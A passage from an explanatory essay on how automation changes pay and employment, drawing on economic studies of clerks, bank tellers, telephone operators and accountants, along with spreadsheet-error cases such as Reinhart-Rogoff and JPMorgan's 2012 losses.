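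Linguists have an index that scores words by how common they are and how widely they are used across subjects. Autor and Thompson used a version calculated from 60,000 samples of texts that American students read, from fourth grade to college. "Color" scores 61.0, and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 30.5. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that specialist words scored high, then averaged the scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also adjusted the index with a list of 3,000 words familiar to fourth graders, because some everyday words, such as "mop", are rare in print.

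This way of measuring skill predicts pay fairly well, though it looks crude. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. Some of the difference remains between occupations whose workers have similar schooling. The method also makes odd mistakes, such as ranking dental assistants well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Among managers, higher scores go with slightly lower pay, probably because official descriptions of executive jobs are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

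Autor and Thompson also had to find out which tasks had disappeared. They compared two government catalogues of jobs, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* from 1977 and the O\*NET database from 2018, which almost never use the same words for the same task. They used an OpenAI language model to turn each task description into a point in a mathematical space where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough neighbour from 2018 and as removed if it didn't. They counted a 2018 task as added if it had no close neighbour from 1977. They decided how close was close enough after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

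File clerks still sorted and filed, though these tasks were described in different words. They no longer punched data onto cards, and they began typing data into computers. The removed tasks were easy, so losing them raised the occupation's average expertise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The added tasks were even easier and lowered it by slightly more. The expertise a job requires therefore also depends on the new work employers add to it.

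### Pay and jobs in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with changes in pay and employment from 1980 to 2018 in 303 occupations, which cover nearly all civilian work in the United States. The table gives their estimates per decade. Each row holds the other factor constant and compares occupations within the same broad group, such as clerical work.

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Number of workers |
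|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | about 2 percent higher | about 5 percent lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | about 3 percent higher | about 14 percent higher |

When an occupation gains tasks, its pay and employment both tend to rise, which is consistent with employers wanting more of its work. Pay also tends to rise when the work requires more expertise, but employment tends to fall, as we would expect if fewer people could do it. The older task models explain the effect of the number of tasks, but not of their difficulty.

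The pay result holds separately for tasks that disappeared and tasks that employers added. For employment, nearly all the evidence comes from removed tasks, and the estimate for added ones is too imprecise to be useful. On their own, changes in expertise account for less than 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in job growth. These relationships support the theory but are too weak to forecast what will happen to any one job.

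A correlation like this could also arise if, for example, employers who have to pay more for staff give them harder work. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson asked how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977, whatever its employers actually did later. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, classified the tasks as routine or not, and Autor and Thompson agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked. Half of the 1977 tasks were routine, as were two-thirds of the tasks that had disappeared by 2018.

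Compared with similar occupations, 173 stood to gain expertise from losing their routine work and 127 stood to lose expertise. Relative to the others, pay rose in the first group and fell in the second, by about the same amount for a given change in expertise. This helps explain the long-standing puzzle of why occupations full of routine work shrank for decades without a consistent fall in their pay.

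The employment result is less robust in this version of the test. Across all 300 occupations in the sample, there was no detectable link between the predicted change in expertise and the number of jobs. A strong link appeared only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, some textile machine operators and lathe operators. They excluded these four because the theory assumes that every job keeps some work that only people can do, and machines and imports had taken nearly all of the work in these occupations. The theory therefore doesn't cover the kind of collapse that workers worried about automation probably fear.

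Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the same idea on AI. They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages rose where AI could do the routine parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialized parts, as in some junior software engineering. The rise was slight over the two and a half years after the release, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Postings for heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.1 percent on average. These findings support the theory's claims about pay with data not used to develop it, though over a much shorter period than four decades.

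### Who holds the job, and what else they can do

In Autor and Thompson's model, average pay falls when a job opens up because the incumbents earn less and less expert workers join them. Both effects seemed to be present in the data, but the estimates were too imprecise to determine how much each contributed.

Bookkeeping clerks' pay rose by 39 percent between 1980 and 2018, but average pay for all workers in the same data rose by about a quarter, so the clerks gained only about a tenth relative to the average worker. Most bookkeepers were women, and women's average pay rose by roughly 40 percent. The clerks may have gained more from whatever raised women's pay in general, including more schooling, than from the loss of their routine tasks. The inventory clerks are better evidence for the theory, because their 13 percent fall in pay is harder to explain by general trends. Average pay for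 workers with only a high school diploma stayed roughly level.

Ranking everyone on a single scale of expertise is a larger simplification. A bookkeeper may be fast and accurate with a ledger but bad at dealing with angry suppliers, while the clerk at the next desk is the opposite. A single scale implies that one of them can do everything the other can. The economists Freund and Mann built a model in which workers have separate skills for separate tasks, and used it to estimate the effects of large language models. In their estimates, workers in highly exposed office jobs who specialize in processing information leave and lose pay. Those who are better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more, because their jobs come to consist mostly of what they do well. So pay can rise for one worker and fall for another with the same job title, and the occupation's average pay would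 not show it.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticizes task-based models because displaced workers in them move smoothly into other work. The same criticism applies here, since the ten clerks in the invented town go from $120 to $60 a day without any time unemployed. In reality, people may look for work for months or retire early, as many older office workers did.

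### How many sets of books does a shop need?

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible reason why the number of bookkeeping clerks fell. Their model assumes that the elasticity of demand is above one for every occupation, meaning that when work gets cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to keep everyone busy. But if companies already had nearly all the bookkeeping they wanted, they would have needed fewer clerks as each clerk got faster.

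Suppose the shops in the invented town want exactly ten sets of books a day, whatever the price. Once the machine copies the invoices, ten sets take 40 hours instead of 60, which is enough work for fewer than seven clerks. Three or four of the ten clerks have to find other work, although all are as qualified as before. With ten clerks competing for seven jobs, their pay would normally fall. But if the worst-paid clerks leave, the average pay of those who remain can still rise.

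For bookkeeping clerks, this explanation is at least as believable as a shortage of people who could do the job. A shop needs its books balanced once and won't pay to have it done again just because the price has halved.

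## When does cheaper work mean more jobs, and when fewer?

Whether faster work leads to more jobs or fewer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly customers respond to a lower price. A shop needs its books balanced only once, but it might pay for many more answers about its budget if each cost less.

### Doubling what each worker produces

The economist Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the basic result for a competitive market, where the price falls in step with the labour that each unit takes. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor *A* while wages stay the same. The price drops to 1/*A* of its old level. If the elasticity is *e* and doesn't change, customers buy *A* to the power *e* times as much. Each unit takes only 1/*A* of the labour, so the number of jobs changes by this factor:

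A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

If productivity doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much, and producing it takes 1.41 times as many workers. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much, but the industry needs only 0.71 times as many workers. An elasticity of one leaves the number of jobs unchanged. Customers buy more in all three cases, so growth in demand does not by itself mean more jobs.

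Faster automation magnifies the effect on jobs, whether it adds or removes them. Bessen points out that when the elasticity of demand is above one, rapid automation creates jobs faster than slow automation does.

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using fuel more efficiently could increase the total amount people burned, because it made whatever they used the fuel for cheaper. Much of the cautious optimism about AI and jobs rests on this "Jevons paradox", according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. The paper sets two conditions for applying the paradox to an occupation. Customers must buy much more when the price of the whole bundle of tasks falls, and technology must be a poor substitute for the part that people still do.

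A third condition is that the price falls. The accountant in Levy's article who held back a finished rush job for two days still sold it as slow work, so the new speed gave clients no reason to order more.

### A hundred questions about the budget

There was a lot of unmet demand for accounting in 1979, because clients could afford to ask only their most important questions. A hypothetical company shows what happens when answers become cheaper.

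Suppose a company has 100 questions about its finances. The most valuable answer is worth $100 to it, the next $99, and so on down to $1. Its accountant charges $20 an hour, and the company buys every answer that is worth more than it costs.

| Time per answer | Price per answer | Answers bought | Accountant's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $80 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 hours | $40 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 hour | $20 | 80 | 80 |
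| 30 minutes | $10 | 90 | 45 |

The first doubling of speed gives the accountant 50% more work, because 40 questions that had been too expensive are now worth asking. The second doubling brings the work back to its original amount, and the third cuts it by almost half. The work falls because the company runs out of questions, even though it values the answers the same as before.

Real companies can think of new questions, which delays the decline. Early spreadsheet users such as the property investor Dick York asked questions they probably wouldn't have paid an accountant to answer. This suggests that accounting was near the top of the table when the spreadsheet arrived.

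The job figures are less clear, since the number of accountants grew no faster than total employment between 1987 and 2000. Demand for analysis may have grown a great deal, but management analysts, financial managers and clients could now do some of the work.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen found the same rise and fall in manufacturing, over a much longer time. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) recounts that power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Over the century, the hourly output of American cotton workers rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. That would more than triple the work, though a larger and richer population would have bought some of the extra cloth even if prices had not fallen.

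By the late twentieth century, productivity was still rising but jobs were disappearing. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steelmaking employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

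His explanation goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 about the price of stone. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it benefit, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Some uses of cloth are also worth more than others. Almost anyone would pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, a price cut leads to many new uses. Once people have their clothes and curtains, another cut leads to hardly any.

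Bessen proves that this produces a turning point, a price above which the elasticity is greater than one and below which it is less than one. The proof holds under several common assumptions about how the values are spread, including the bell curve and the even spread of the hundred questions. He then fits the model to historical data on prices, incomes and consumption for three industries.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
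|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Doubling productivity would have more than doubled the number of cotton workers at the 1810 elasticity, but halved it at the 1995 elasticity.

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The model follows actual consumption closely, but so would many smooth curves, because consumption and prices each moved steadily in one direction for most of the period. Still, the estimates fall from well above one to well below one, a change large enough to hold even if they are considerably off, and the job figures show the same reversal.

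Rising incomes don't necessarily save jobs in an industry whose customers already have as much of its product as they want. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* gives the example of households that don't buy more cars or fridges as they get richer, but do want more health care. Productivity gains in factories can therefore create jobs in hospitals, which helps total employment but does little for car workers.

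The claim that demand will grow therefore applies to a particular market at a particular price, and only evidence from that market can support it. An elasticity measured when most people couldn't afford a product is a poor guide to demand once they can. Partly for this reason, Bessen limited his argument about AI to the next ten or twenty years. He thought demand for financial and health services might be highly elastic at the time, but could become inelastic, as it did for textiles, if AI made those services much cheaper.

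### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. American banks rapidly increased their use of automated teller machines (ATMs) from the mid-1990s, which took over tellers' most common tasks, dispensing cash and taking deposits. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, in the hope of selling them other services.

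Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so these figures imply about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches. This supports Bessen's claim that teller jobs did not disappear, but popular versions of the story are often more optimistic. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* presents the 472,000 tellers of 2018 as a sign that people and machines can prosper together. In August 2026, Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, used the story to argue that AI's effect on jobs was "still in an ATM phase".

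ATMs probably weren't the only reason banks opened new branches. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) write in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that deregulation made the long expansion possible by allowing a wave of bank mergers in the 1980s and 1990s. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Banks closed more than 4,000 in 2020 alone.

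Narayanan and colleagues trace the branch closures to customers who bank on their phones and move their money to whichever bank pays the most interest. Banks have recently closed about 5 percent of branches a year in areas where customers are quickest to do this, compared with less than 2 percent where they are slowest. The essayist David Oks likewise blames the iPhone, not the ATM, for the loss of teller jobs. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, and tellers kept their jobs because banks wanted more branches. Banking apps did not protect tellers in this way because they gave customers less reason to visit a branch.

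The Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated how fast teller jobs would disappear. It expected the number of tellers to fall from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024, according to Metro's *Why bank tellers won't become extinct any time soon*. The Bureau's *Tellers* puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, a loss of about 180,000 jobs instead of 40,000. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010. The Bureau now projects a further fall to 294,500 by 2035.

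Someone who studied the tellers in 2004 would reasonably have concluded from the data that automation had been harmless, but that conclusion was a poor guide to the next twenty years.

### When the machine does nearly everything

In all these cases people kept part of the work, which has been the usual outcome. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Others had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators.

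Extending the earlier arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether a machine does most of a job or all of it. Suppose a unit of work costs $1, all of it wages, and the elasticity is 1.5. A machine then takes over a share *s* of the labour and costs 5 cents per unit. Wages don't change, so the new price in dollars is 1 − *s* + 0.05. The number of jobs, compared with the start, is the share of labour still done by people (1 − *s*) multiplied by the amount customers buy at the new price. The last column repeats the calculation with an elasticity of 0.5.

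| Machine's share of the labour | Price | Amount bought | Jobs, elasticity 1.5 | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the machine) | $1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | $0.55 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 90% | $0.15 | 17.2 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| 99% | $0.06 | 68.0 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 100% | $0.05 | 89.4 | 0 | 0 |

The "Amount bought" column is for an elasticity of 1.5. At that elasticity, jobs grow until the machine does 90 percent of the labour, when there are 72 percent more of them than before automation. After that, jobs decline. As the machine's share rises from 90 to 99 percent, the price falls from 15 cents to 6 and customers buy about four times as much, but each unit takes only a tenth as much human labour as it did at 90 percent. The price can't fall below the machine's cost of 5 cents, which limits how much customers will buy, but the human labour in each unit can fall to zero.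 Employment is back to its starting level when the machine's share is a little over 98 percent.

With a cheaper machine, the jobs disappear more abruptly. If it costs 1 cent a unit instead of 5, jobs keep growing until the machine does 98 percent of the labour, and reach 3.85 times their original number. Automating the last 2 percent then eliminates them all. Workers in such an occupation would see decades of job growth first, much as pay keeps rising in Autor and Thompson's model until machines can do the last expert task.

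The example assumes that the elasticity stays at 1.5 even as customers buy 17 or 68 times as much, which makes the outcome look better for workers. If demand levels off, as it did for cloth, employment would peak earlier and at a lower level.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators show what happens when a machine takes over a job's entire main task. In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were operators, and they mostly connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around that time AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, began replacing them with mechanical switches and rotary dials, which let callers make the connection themselves. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the changeover to dialing took a few minutes, after which the local operators had no calls to connect.

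Telephone companies automated because demand for service was growing. Every new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others, so connecting calls by hand became more complicated and expensive as the network expanded. The Jevons argument suggests that growing demand should have helped the operators, but automatic switches handled the extra calls.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and old newspapers to find out when each city switched to dial telephones. Cities switched at different times, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with local jobs, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare places that had automated with places that hadn't yet. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939. In the smaller cities in the study, the number of operators aged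 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as dial telephones arrived. The remaining operators tended to be older and handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more training.

Many of the women who lost their jobs had married and changed their names by the next census, which made them hard to find. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared each one, where they could, with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

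Operators whose city had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. The effect looks small only because most operators left within a few years anyway, with turnover as high as 40 percent a year. Career operators lost more. Women over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, much as older office workers retired early when computers came in. Operators of any age who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

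A government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, gives some idea of the short-term effects. A year after the change, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Girls who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate was about the same as in cities without dials, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the number of operator jobs lost. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by about 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses by about 0.8. So some found office work that paid about as well as the switchboard, and others took jobs that paid less.

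The new jobs had little to do with cheaper telephone calls, since dialling did not raise productivity much in the rest of the economy. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new kinds of work for young women who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company. How well these women's employment recovered depended on how much other employers were hiring. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, or where the Depression had left demand weak, the loss of switchboard jobs seems to have outweighed the new work.

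## Why did people still pay accountants once anyone could do the sums?

The spreadsheet let a shop owner do the arithmetic alone, but arithmetic was only part of an accountant's job. Clients still paid accountants to decide what to count, know the rules, explain the result and answer for it. Telephone operators, by contrast, lost their jobs because dial telephones did all of their main task.

### A correct budget with the wrong answer

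The shop in the earlier example owed its bank $40,000 and had an overdraft limit of $50,000. At 15 percent interest, its budget shows about $15,000 of unused credit at the end of February. Suppose the owner lets customers buy a third of the goods on credit from January and pay two months later. The shop still sells $30,000 of goods a month, but it collects only $20,000 a month in January and February. By the end of February it owes just over $55,000, more than the bank allows.

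Every formula in that budget is right, but the owner entered sales in a row that should have held cash received. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that a technically correct spreadsheet may still produce the wrong numbers. An accountant who had seen other profitable shops run out of cash would probably have asked about late payers before opening the program.

Accountants also knew the rules, which the program didn't supply. If the shop buys a van for $12,000, the cash goes at once, but accounting rules spread the cost over the years in which the shop uses the van, and tax law may set a different timetable. Somebody has to know which figure the bank wants and which the tax office wants. The owner also needs advice on whether to stop selling on credit or ask for a larger overdraft, which depends partly on what the bank is likely to accept.

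### How often working spreadsheets are wrong

Spreadsheets let people without this knowledge build financial models, but they also gave everyone, accountants included, a new way to make mistakes. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), the information-systems researcher Raymond Panko collected seven audits of spreadsheets in everyday use, which together found errors in 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from one study that counted only errors large enough to increase a tax bill. In the audits from 1997 onwards, which mostly used more thorough methods, 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets had errors, and the two largest of those audits counted only serious errors.

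The share of individual cells with errors is much lower. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) gives an average of 5.2 percent from a later collection of Panko's, and 1.79 percent from an audit of 270,722 formulas by Powell and colleagues. A low rate for each formula still leads to a high rate for each spreadsheet. If a proportion *p* of formulas is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among *n* different formulas is:

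1 − (1 − p)^n

The shop's budget has seven different formulas, which the owner copies into 78 cells. If one formula in fifty is wrong, the chance of an error somewhere is about 13 percent. In a spreadsheet with 200 different formulas, it is 98 percent. Even if only one formula in 250 is wrong, the larger spreadsheet has a 55 percent chance of containing an error.

These figures don't show that most spreadsheets mislead people. The auditors defined errors differently, and they may have picked spreadsheets that already looked suspicious. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) describes another audit, in which Powell and colleagues found errors in 14 of 25 spreadsheets. They flagged 381 possible errors, but the people who had built the spreadsheets confirmed only 117. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on controlling spreadsheets, reports that two professional spreadsheet auditors told Panko that about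 5 percent of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors.

People are also bad at judging their own work. In one experiment that Panko describes, the typical student estimated a 10 percent chance of having made a mistake, but 86 percent of the students had made one. Even experienced people catch only about half the errors when they inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell on their own. In another experiment, business students with at least 250 hours of practice did not do significantly better than beginners, though only 17 students had that much practice.

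Having other people look at a spreadsheet seems to help more than practice does, but it is uncertain by how much. In one of Panko's experiments, 86 percent of the spreadsheets that students built alone had errors, compared with 27 percent of those built by groups of three. In an earlier experiment, groups of four did only a little better, with errors in 64 percent of their spreadsheets compared with 79 percent for individuals.

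Professional accountants make the same mistakes. In 1995 a tax accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a loss of $1.3 billion, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) includes this case among 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, 71 of which came from ordinary mistakes in formulas, typing or moving data. They argue that the harm depended less on the type of error than on what people used the spreadsheet to decide and who checked it. An arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. After a similar mistake in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, officials found about $330,000 they hadn't expected.

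The reported disasters make it doubtful that clients paid accountants for error-free arithmetic, though such cases are not a fair sample of all errors. A careful client had a better reason to pay for a second person to check the work and ask whether the answer made sense.

### Five missing countries

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much lower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90 percent of national income. For 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009, they calculated that growth above that level averaged −0.1 percent a year. Politicians who wanted to cut government spending often cited the work, and it was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in the budget plan the US House of Representatives passed in 2013.

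Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the data on the economists' website. They asked for the working spreadsheet and found that a formula meant to average rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. With all the data included and every year in every country counted equally, average growth was 2.2 percent.

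The missing rows explain little of the difference, though they became famous. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also averaged each country's growth first and then averaged the countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as one with nineteen. Herndon and colleagues calculated the effect of each step.

| What Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation did | Average growth above 90% debt |
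|---|---|
| None of these: all data, every year equal | 2.2% |
| Formula missed five countries | 1.9% |
| Left out the early postwar years | 1.9% |
| Gave every country equal weight | 1.9% |
| Left out the years and gave countries equal weight | 0.3% |
| Both of those, and the formula missed five countries | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a figure copied wrongly | −0.1% |

The two choices distort the result far more together than separately because of New Zealand. Without the early years, its only year of high debt is 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. Weighting countries equally then makes that one year count as much as Britain's nineteen years of high debt, when growth averaged 2.4 percent.

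The formula missed five countries, but only Belgium affected this result once the economists had made their other choices. Austria and Denmark never had debts that high, and the choice of years had already excluded Australia and Canada. Leaving out Belgium lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.0 percent. The formula error therefore accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the total difference of 2.3, a copying error for 0.1, and the two choices for the remaining 1.9.

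Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits the coding error and calls it minor, which is fair. He defends equal weights as normal in international finance because they stop one country's peculiarities from dominating, and says he and Reinhart excluded the early years because they still had doubts about the data. He adds that their median estimates were close to the corrected figure, and that their fuller 2012 paper had already put average growth at 2.3 percent.

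Weighting countries equally is defensible in general, and Herndon and colleagues concede that nineteen British years in a row may not be worth nineteen times as much as one year elsewhere. But it is hard to justify letting one bad year in New Zealand make up a seventh of the result. A program that highlighted incomplete ranges would have caught the missing countries, though somebody had to look at the figures country by country to notice the problem with New Zealand.

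### A lower estimate of risk

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on contracts whose value depended on the risk that companies would default on their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which made the trades, had a limit of $95 million on its "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose in a day of ordinary trading. The office exceeded the limit in January 2012, and the bank approved a new way of calculating the estimate. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the old model estimated the office's value at risk at $132 million on 27 January, and the new one estimated it at $66 million.

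The new model ran on spreadsheets, and its designer typed data into them by hand, often for hours a day. One formula was meant to measure the relative change in a default rate by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which is twice as large. If a rate moved from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the formula gave a change of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5. The error probably lowered the estimate of risk, but the bank's own inquiry could not determine by how much. It doesn't explain the whole fall from $132 million, because staff had expected the new method to produce a much lower figure anyway.

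The bank's reviewers had called the manual process "error prone" and approved the model on condition that the office automated it, but nobody followed up. Managers discussed lowering the limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but left it at $95 million. Even the lower limit might not have been enough, because on 6 April, when the press first reported the trades, the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million.

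Other warnings did not depend on this spreadsheet. By the end of February, a separate measure of what the portfolio could lose in a very bad year was $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". Between January and April, the office went over its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, while the net face value of its contracts rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

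The wrong formula may still have mattered, because the trader in charge later wrote that the limit had been one of the things holding him back in January. But managers who ignored hundreds of other warnings might well have found a way around this one. They also let the man who designed the model run it and report to the people whose trades it measured, so nobody independent could find his mistake.

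In *Snobby About Excel*, the economist Brad DeLong describes an old rule among serious professionals for avoiding this kind of trouble. People could experiment in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild the work, check it and take responsibility for it before it became public.

### Who may sign

The law reserves some paid work for accountants. A shop owner can prepare financial statements in Excel, but in the United States, state licensing rules generally allow only certified public accountants to issue the standard reports on them. In an audit, the accountant tests the figures and gives an opinion on them. A review is a lighter check, and in a compilation the accountant puts the client's figures into the proper form without vouching for them.

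Licensing laws limit who can sign off on a company's accounts, and companies whose shares trade publicly are legally required to have independent accountants audit their yearly statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money on newly issued shares can also sue the accountants who certified false figures in the offering documents, unless the accountants can show that they investigated reasonably. Part of an audit fee therefore pays the accountant for taking on legal liability.

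The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added more work of this kind. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year. These are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts right, such as having a second person approve payments. At larger companies, which had to comply from late 2004, the outside auditor must report on the controls too. The accounting firm Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies* explains that an auditor can't audit its own work, so a company that needs help designing its controls has to get it from somebody else.

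The effect on demand was large and quick. Haskell & White, a Californian accounting firm, offered its staff $20,000 for referring an experienced accountant it hired. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that audit fees rose by more than 80 percent at companies subject to the new audit rule and by more than 40 percent at smaller public companies not yet subject to it. Kim and colleagues also found that more accountants left private companies and small accounting firms for public companies and the largest auditors.

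Accountants' hourly pay rose $1.11 more in the states where they were scarcest than in the states where they were most plentiful, or about 4 percent of average pay at the time. That figure measures only the difference between the two groups of states, so the effect on accountants' pay nationally was probably larger.

The scandals could have made investors and company directors want more checking even without a new law, which may explain some of the rise in fees at exempt companies. Competition for the same accountants probably explains the rest. But fees rose about twice as much at companies subject to the rule, and caution after Enron doesn't easily explain that gap.

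Companies would not have chosen much of the new work. An early government study, reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, found that small public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest. At some of the small companies, staff accountants spent up to 90 percent of their time on compliance. Two decades later, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, still found costs 19 percent higher at companies subject to the audit rule than at exempt ones, though its sample was too small to represent all companies.

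### Scarce judgment or a required signature?

Accountants may have survived because judgment stayed scarce when arithmetic became easy, as the theory of expertise would predict. Or they may have survived because the law reserved work for them and made companies buy it. We can't learn much about which explanation is right from public companies, since they have to pay for an audit whether or not they value it.

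Private companies are better evidence than public ones, because no US law makes them publish accounts or have an audit. In a 2004 survey by the accountants' professional body, which Kim and colleagues cite, more than 80 percent of private companies prepared financial statements anyway. Among those with revenue under $5 million, 58 percent used an outside accountant to do it. But most private companies do not have an audit, the fullest form of checking.

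Private companies that bought accounting software also continued to want accountants' judgment. Kim and colleagues studied accountants' CVs and found that the software led them to take on more purchasing, planning and cash-flow management, which no law reserves for accountants. People write CVs to impress employers, so the change may be smaller than it looks. The number of accountants per private company also fell in the states where accountants were scarcest, so this work did not keep all of them employed there.

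Some private companies buy an accountant's signature without being legally required to, often because a bank that can't inspect the books wants someone to answer for them before it lends. After Sarbanes-Oxley, these companies became only 6.3 percent less likely to give their banks financial statements checked by an independent accountant. If their fees rose by 40 percent, as fees did at exempt public companies, their elasticity of demand was only about 0.16. Licensing still determines who can provide the signature, and helps to keep the price up.

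Pay in other occupations casts some doubt on the idea that accountants' judgment was especially scarce. Finance graduates need no accounting licence to analyse a company, and their pay rose with software spending in the 2010s while accounting graduates' pay did not. If judgment about money became more valuable, much of the gain went to people outside accounting. Legal requirements for audits were not reduced in those years, so the law preserved a market for accountants without guaranteeing them higher pay.

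On this evidence, small private clients pay accountants mostly for their judgment, although some of that judgment is about tax and is valuable only because tax law is complicated. The law explains much of the demand for audits at public companies and most of the jump after 2002. A change in the rules would be a better test than any of these comparisons. In June 2025 the chair of a congressional subcommittee complained that the audit of controls could cost a company more than $1 million a year (Ho, 2025, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). The acting head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, had also called for reconsidering which companies need it (Ho, 2025, *New SEC Leadership Will Likely Exempt More Companies From Section 404(b)*). If regulators exempt more companies, the number that keep paying for the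 audit will show how many wanted it for its own sake.

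## Which crafts lost their value when software did the expert part?

The spreadsheet took over an accountant's arithmetic and left the harder work of judging and explaining. Typesetters, taxi drivers and translators fared worse because software took over the skill that had set them apart. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts falling pay in such cases.

### From hot metal to the laser printer

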